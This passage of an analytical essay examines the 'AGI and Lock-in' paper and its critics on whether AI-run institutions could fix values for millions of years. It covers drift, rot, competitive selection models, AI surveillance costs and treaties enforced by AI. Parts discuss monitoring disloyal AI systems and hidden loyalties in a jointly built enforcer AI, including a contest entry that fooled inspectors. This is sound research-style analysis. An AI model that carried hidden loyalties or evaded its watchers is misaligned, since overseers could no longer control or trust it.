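The civilisation could try locking in one specific design of hedonium instead of pleasure in general. The commenter answered that the original design might already be flawed. A false argument could also lead the civilisation to pursue even this narrower goal badly, for instance by making a bad bargain with distant civilisations it could never contact. The commenter hoped people would one day understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI systems without such flaws, but didn't know how to show that this was feasible.

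One of the authors broadly agreed that if a civilisation wanted to keep examining its values, it would remain an open question whether its thinking was reliable. It could improve its chances of getting it right by repeating the inquiry under many different conditions and having many different people and AI systems review each argument. The variety is important because a reviewer with a different design might not share another reviewer's flaw. But the institution would then have to align several kinds of mind with the founders' values, and disagreements among those minds might reflect different values rather than a mistake.

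According to another, more optimistic reply in the thread, competent civilisations that wanted correct answers would probably find them, at least where correctness is well defined, because it's hard for large numbers of open-minded people with unlimited time to stay wrong forever. That seems plausible, but a civilisation might find its mistake only after it had put the matter of several galaxies to the wrong use.

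### The price of halting inquiry

An institution could instead avoid dangerous arguments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could train weak AI systems to recognise arguments that had caused trouble before and keep other agents away from them. It could also stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Even incoherent values might then last, because nobody would examine them closely enough to notice the incoherence. If it feared any new dilemma that technology might raise, it could halt technological progress as well.

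The commenter doubted that any filter could reliably catch arguments that exploit an unknown flaw. The reply was that an institution could be "unreasonably conservative" by giving most of its AI systems narrow jobs, letting a few work on technology and allowing none to do anything like ethics or philosophy, but that this seemed like a bad idea.

Separating technology from philosophy would also be difficult, as the commenter pointed out, because people often have to answer philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely. Mind copying, for example, raises the question of who counts as a voter. Banning it would spare the judge that question. Banning all new technology would be much more harmful, since it could leave the institution unable to leave Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, or vulnerable to rivals that kept developing new technology.

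Wei Dai's criticism, that feasibility matters little if lock-in destroys most of the future's value, is strongest here. Suppose the pleasure-seeking civilisation bans further research, and a correct new design would have been 100 times better than its current one. The civilisation keeps its values stable but loses 99% of what those values could have achieved. One possible reply is that "AGI and Lock-in" claims only that lock-in is feasible. That is enough for a warning about tyrants, because a ruler who cares only about being obeyed might not mind the loss. But it gives little reason to expect a thoughtful institution to choose this kind of stability.

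Institutions that keep inquiring might all reach similar conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues concede that this could happen if some form of moral realism is true, that is, if moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion. It could also happen through evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents who reason alike have grounds to help one another even without contact, because each agent's choice is evidence of what the others will choose.

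In that case, philosophically ambitious institutions could not stabilise many different sets of values. Only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could do so, and "AGI and Lock-in" expresses the hope that these would be rare. The future might still be very stable, but its values would depend less on who founded the first lasting institution.

### Whether old institutions rot

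Robin Hanson, the economist behind the model of interstellar settlement discussed earlier, has argued that large, old systems tend to rot. For example, programmers patch software to meet new needs, later patches come to depend on earlier ones, and eventually the program is so hard to change that it's easier to start again. Something similar may happen to laws and bureaucracies as they accumulate rules and exceptions.

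Ending ageing might not solve this problem. A group whose members never die can still accumulate outdated procedures and factions, and members who never leave may defend arrangements that suit them.

The defences against drift only partly address rot. Resetting an agent doesn't repair the rules, records and machines that connect it to others, where much of the rot may lie. The institution could also store a working copy of its entire organisation and restart that. But if the world had changed since the copy was made, the restored organisation would have to adapt again, and repeated adaptation causes the rot. Cheap AI labour could rebuild old systems from scratch, but each rebuild would be another chance to misinterpret what the founders wanted.

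Rot is therefore a weaker objection if the institution stagnates completely, and so needs few changes, than if it keeps growing for billions of years. Rot also threatens an institution's competence more directly than its loyalty. A rotten institution might still pursue its founders' goals but get worse at achieving them. When a company decays, a younger competitor usually takes its customers, but a dominant institution would have no competitor and might decline for a very long time before it fell.

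## Would competition prevent or undo lock-in?

Perfect copying stops errors from creating new values, but it doesn't stop selection, the spread of some existing values at the expense of others. If two groups copy their values perfectly but one grows slightly faster, after long enough the faster one will hold almost everything, even though neither group's values have changed.

A simple model gives a sense of the speed. Two groups share a fixed stock of resources, and *x* is the share held by the group at a disadvantage. Each group grows in proportion to what it already has, but the disadvantaged group's growth rate is lower by *s*. Because the total is fixed, one group's gain is the other's loss, and the share changes at the rate

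d*x*/d*t* = −*s* · *x*(1 − *x*)

The ratio of the two groups' holdings, *x*/(1 − *x*), then shrinks to e^(−*st*) times its initial value over *t* years. At *s* = 0.1% a year, a group that starts with half of everything has 27% after 1,000 years and about 0.005% after 10,000.

This is only an illustration, since nobody knows what *s* would be for future civilisations, and it probably wouldn't stay constant. But the outcome depends only on *s* multiplied by *t*, so a handicap a thousand times smaller leads to the same collapse in ten million years. To last that long, an institution has to bring *s* to zero or keep its rivals from taking what it holds.

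### A future nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming fed more people on the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have rejected the change if they had had a choice.

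In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi grants that nobody left memoirs of the transition to farming and that farming may have been better after all. The definition depends on whether anyone could have chosen the change beforehand. Approval afterwards proves little, because competition can also change what people want. If employers kept copying the digital workers who most enjoyed their jobs, the resulting population would presumably be content with a world of work.

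Most people today live well above subsistence, and countries can survive with policies that put them at a disadvantage, so modern life may seem free of such pressures. Assadi thinks this may not last, because economic growth must slow as technology approaches the best possible way of doing each task, and digital minds would be very easy to copy. Population could then catch up with wealth, leaving few resources for anything that doesn't help in competition.

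Assadi argues that any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban advantageous practices that nobody wants to see spread. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a government, much as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots, rotated through them and policed the system themselves. Strong defensive advantage, meaning that holding territory is much easier than taking it, would let each group ignore its competitors. The sea once protected the Andaman Islanders this way by keeping farmers out.

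Assadi turns this into a lower bound on probability, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the other two)

Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers. Factors of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, would give a chance of at least 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18%. High confidence in a single condition could bring this bound below 1%. If the first two factors stayed at 0.6, the third would have to be below about 0.028, which means being more than 97% confident of strong defensive advantage even if the other two conditions fail. Three factors of 0.2 would also bring the bound below 1%, which means being 80% confident of each condition even if the earlier ones fail.

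The bound holds only if competition always wins when all three conditions are absent. Assadi introduces this premise as a view a reader might take, but later treats it as a deduction. It isn't a logical truth, because competition has nothing to select if all values do equally well. Assadi also points out that rapid technological change can interrupt selection, because practices that work at one level of technology may not work at the next. If competition would win only half the time without the three conditions, the bound in the example falls to 9%, which is still far too high to dismiss but much weaker than the one the formula gives.

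### Could a dominant institution hold its rivals down?

*AGI and Lock-in* relies mainly on a dominant institution, something like a world government. Assadi gives some reasons to think one could arise. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. In the share model, the same relative gain would take the country only to about 76%. Even 95% might not be enough for conquest, since a coalition with the other 5% could still have nuclear weapons.

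Finnveden and colleagues accept that new technologies have favoured new values in the past. Agriculture brought larger groups together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more accepting of it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. But they argue that such effects matter only when the competing sides start out fairly equal. They find it implausible that a new technology would favour a powerless faction's values enough to overturn a coalition that is already dominant.

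But size alone wouldn't protect that coalition. In the share model, a faction that starts with a millionth of all resources and grows 0.1% a year faster than the rest holds half of them after about 13,800 years. The institution must therefore stop rivals from growing or adopt whatever gives them their advantage. AI agents should be able to adopt it more easily than people could, if the agents' values constrain their actions as little as Finnveden and colleagues expect.

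"AGI and Lock-in" also predicts that new technology will stop causing disruption once a society has invented everything important. Assadi draws nearly the opposite lesson, because a long period without new inventions would give selection time to run its course. Both can be right, since the end of invention would make a dominant institution safer, but if rivals were evenly matched, it would allow a small, lasting advantage to accumulate.

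To stop rivals from growing, an institution has to know what they are doing. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme form of surveillance, in which a loyal, human-level AI system watches each person all the time. They thought that eight of Nvidia's A100 chips probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Renting eight cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so running one watcher around the clock would have cost about $87,600 a year ($10 × 24 × 365).

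World output in 2022 was roughly $12,500 per person, so watching everyone would have cost about seven times world output. It would also have taken about 64 billion chips, when there were only enough to run a few million such systems. The price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the hourly price would be about $1 to $5 in 2026, or $9,000 to $43,000 a year for each person watched, which is still 70% to 340% of 2022 output per person.

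The claim that surveillance would be affordable therefore applies to a later, richer world. If output per head stayed at its 2022 level, the cost of surveillance would fall to 1% of that output between about 2033 and 2059. AI could bring this date forward by speeding up economic growth and the fall in computing prices. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. If this continues, AI systems will eventually far outnumber the people to be watched.

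Disloyal AI systems would be harder to watch than people. A human population grows slowly, but a rival could copy AI systems as quickly as the institution copied its watchers. A watcher might also fail to understand what a more capable system was doing. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by banning more advanced systems. Such a ban would be essential if the institution had made its own AI systems less capable to keep their goals more stable.

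The institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be enough to control dangerous weapons and prevent unauthorised space travel, since a group that escaped could build up its strength elsewhere. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a highly centralised world than in one with many independent powers.

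### If nobody dominates

In the forum thread, Finnveden agreed that rivalry among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. But Finnveden saw a non-trivial chance that one institution would dominate, and another that rivals would set up a stable compromise institution or settle into a stable balance. Finnveden admitted that this was hard to argue for forcefully, and that much of the case was that these outcomes sounded plausible and nobody had argued strongly for a particular alternative.

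A compromise has to hold even when the balance of power changes. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed territory 60–40 instead of fighting. The favoured country is now stronger and may demand more. If the other country foresees this, it may prefer to fight at once. This is a commitment problem, because neither country can guarantee that it will keep to the agreement later.

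Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the countries could jointly design AI systems to embody the compromise and give them the military power to enforce it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill says that both countries would have to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI system and robot on either side was aligned with such a treaty. He thinks this would be possible in principle if people learned enough about how AI systems work internally.

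In the share model, a treaty of this kind could work by banning the practices that give one side its advantage, which would make *s* zero, or by guaranteeing each side its current share regardless of how fast each would otherwise grow.

Assadi doubts that adversaries could safely build the enforcer together. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote code for an imaginary nuclear disarmament inspection that had to look harmless to expert judges but secretly help one country cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a nuclear weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Better methods of checking code might have caught the trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what their shared program did. A treaty between AI-run powers would be much harder to check, since a single hidden loyalty could determine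 who controlled both armies.

Defensive advantage would make trust less necessary. Forethought's essay suggests that star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever first claimed them could keep them indefinitely. A more productive group couldn't use its productivity to take another's territory, so displacement would stop. The model would apply only to the initial race for unclaimed systems. MacAskill acknowledges that past periods of defensive advantage, such as those created by castles and trench warfare, ended when attackers found new methods. Lock-in would require the defensive advantage to last until there were no important weapons left to invent.

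Alternatively, different values might be equally competitive. Finnveden and colleagues raise this possibility, citing the AI researcher Paul Christiano's writing on separating deliberation from competition. People could think about what they wanted while AI systems gathered and protected resources. If those systems were equally good at this whatever their ultimate goals, no set of values would have an advantage, and *s* would be zero.

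Some values may take more resources to preserve than others. An institution that cares exactly what its successors want has to test them carefully and may hesitate to send out copies it can't supervise. A rival that would accept almost any successor can skip the tests and expand sooner. Storage adds almost nothing to this burden, since only a few crucial files need heavy protection, but checking agents that keep learning could take a lot of resources. If it slowed growth by 0.1% a year, the careful institution would lose nearly everything in 10,000 years, as in the model. However, careless rivals might lose more to internal conflict than they saved by not testing.

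A group could avoid another source of disadvantage by delaying its aims. For example, a group that wants to fill the stars with happy people would fall behind one that wants only to expand if it spent its resources on happiness straight away. Shulman pointed out in 2012 that it could instead expand almost as fast as its rival and pursue its real aim only after the race was over. During the race, both groups would behave almost identically, so *s* would be close to zero.

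The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A very small handicap would therefore have limited time to accumulate. A group that started with a half share and lost ground to its rivals at one part in a trillion a year would still have 49.75% after ten billion years. But a group that waits until the race is over to enjoy what it has won would still need protection, because once it stops investing in growth and weapons, it will become a target if its neighbours can still conquer it.

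### What Hanson and Millidge expect from competition

Robin Hanson reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* two months before *AGI and Lock-in* appeared. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world, or competition in a stable universe could make the fittest values the most common. Hanson doubts the takeover scenario because he thinks immortality doesn't bring dominance. People long thought bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly. He also argues that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values, since firms, cities and nations can outlive their members but often change what they care about.

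These examples work better against arguments that rely on immortality alone than against *AGI and Lock-in*, which also relies on error correction, resets and supervision. Firms and cities had none of these. Hanson's doubt about takeover is a stronger objection, because the paper mostly assumes dominance. Hanson also warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears, and he expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under continued competition.

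Hanson thinks that even a power ruling all of Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an alien civilisation might already be stronger at first contact. They reply that contact is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to alien life, so it is unlikely to disrupt a lock-in of a few million years. After contact, the outcome would depend on whether either side could threaten territory the other already held. An institution that still controlled its cluster of galaxies about 150 billion years from now might never face outside interference again, because cosmic expansion would have put almost everything else out of reach.

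The possibility of alien contact is therefore a good reason to doubt that lock-in could last forever, though it gives little reason to doubt that it could last millions of years. Finnveden also pointed out to Assadi that the problem of unchosen futures would recur whenever civilisations from different planets met. Even a civilisation that had ended competition at home might have to compete again.

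Competition might be less destructive than the share model implies. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that it tends to produce diversity and cooperation. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which shrinks its advantage (frequency-dependent selection).

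The share model leaves this out by keeping *s* constant. Suppose instead that *s* equals *k*(*x* − 0.2), where *k* is positive. The group's share of resources then shrinks when it is above 20% and grows when it is below, so it settles at 20%. A group with unpopular values could last a very long time in such a world, even without a treaty or strong defences.

Millidge also thinks competition could favour something like human kindness. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and feelings such as friendship and anger at cheats help hold groups together. But this depends on conditions that AI systems might not meet. The competitors need roughly equal power, gains from trade and a memory of who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, or they wouldn't need general rules against it. The situation would change further if AI systems could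 merge with one another.

A commenter on the published talk accepted that machines might develop trust, coalitions and even play, but saw no good reason to expect that these would include humans. The commenter added that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. This objection seems right. Millidge makes it more plausible that some cooperative values would survive competition, but not that they would be the values people wanted to preserve.

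Millidge is also not confident that many competing minds would stay separate. If joining a large coalition is always better than staying out, everyone may end up in a single super-mind, and Millidge sees no way to undo that. On that view, competition could eventually produce the dominant power that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes.

### When competition is itself a lock-in

Competition that never ends could still count as lock-in, because *AGI and Lock-in* requires only that an important feature of the long-run future become much more predictable than it was. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of many independent groups sending colonisation waves in different directions, after which global coordination becomes permanently impossible. The absence of a common authority would then be locked in.

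Competition could lock in values in the same way. If technology stops changing and the same practices remain advantageous indefinitely, every powerful actor may end up with values from the narrow set that competition favours. This would be global value lock-in, though nobody planned it. It might not last, because long-standing rivals might find a way to stop competing, just as European states formed a union after centuries of fighting one another.

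But this kind of lock-in would undermine the larger claim in "AGI and Lock-in" that society could stabilise in many different forms, with early events deciding which. If the same values win whatever the starting conditions, the founders' choices make little difference in the long run. Those choices could matter for billions of years if defenders had a strong advantage, because each group would keep the territory it had claimed at the start.
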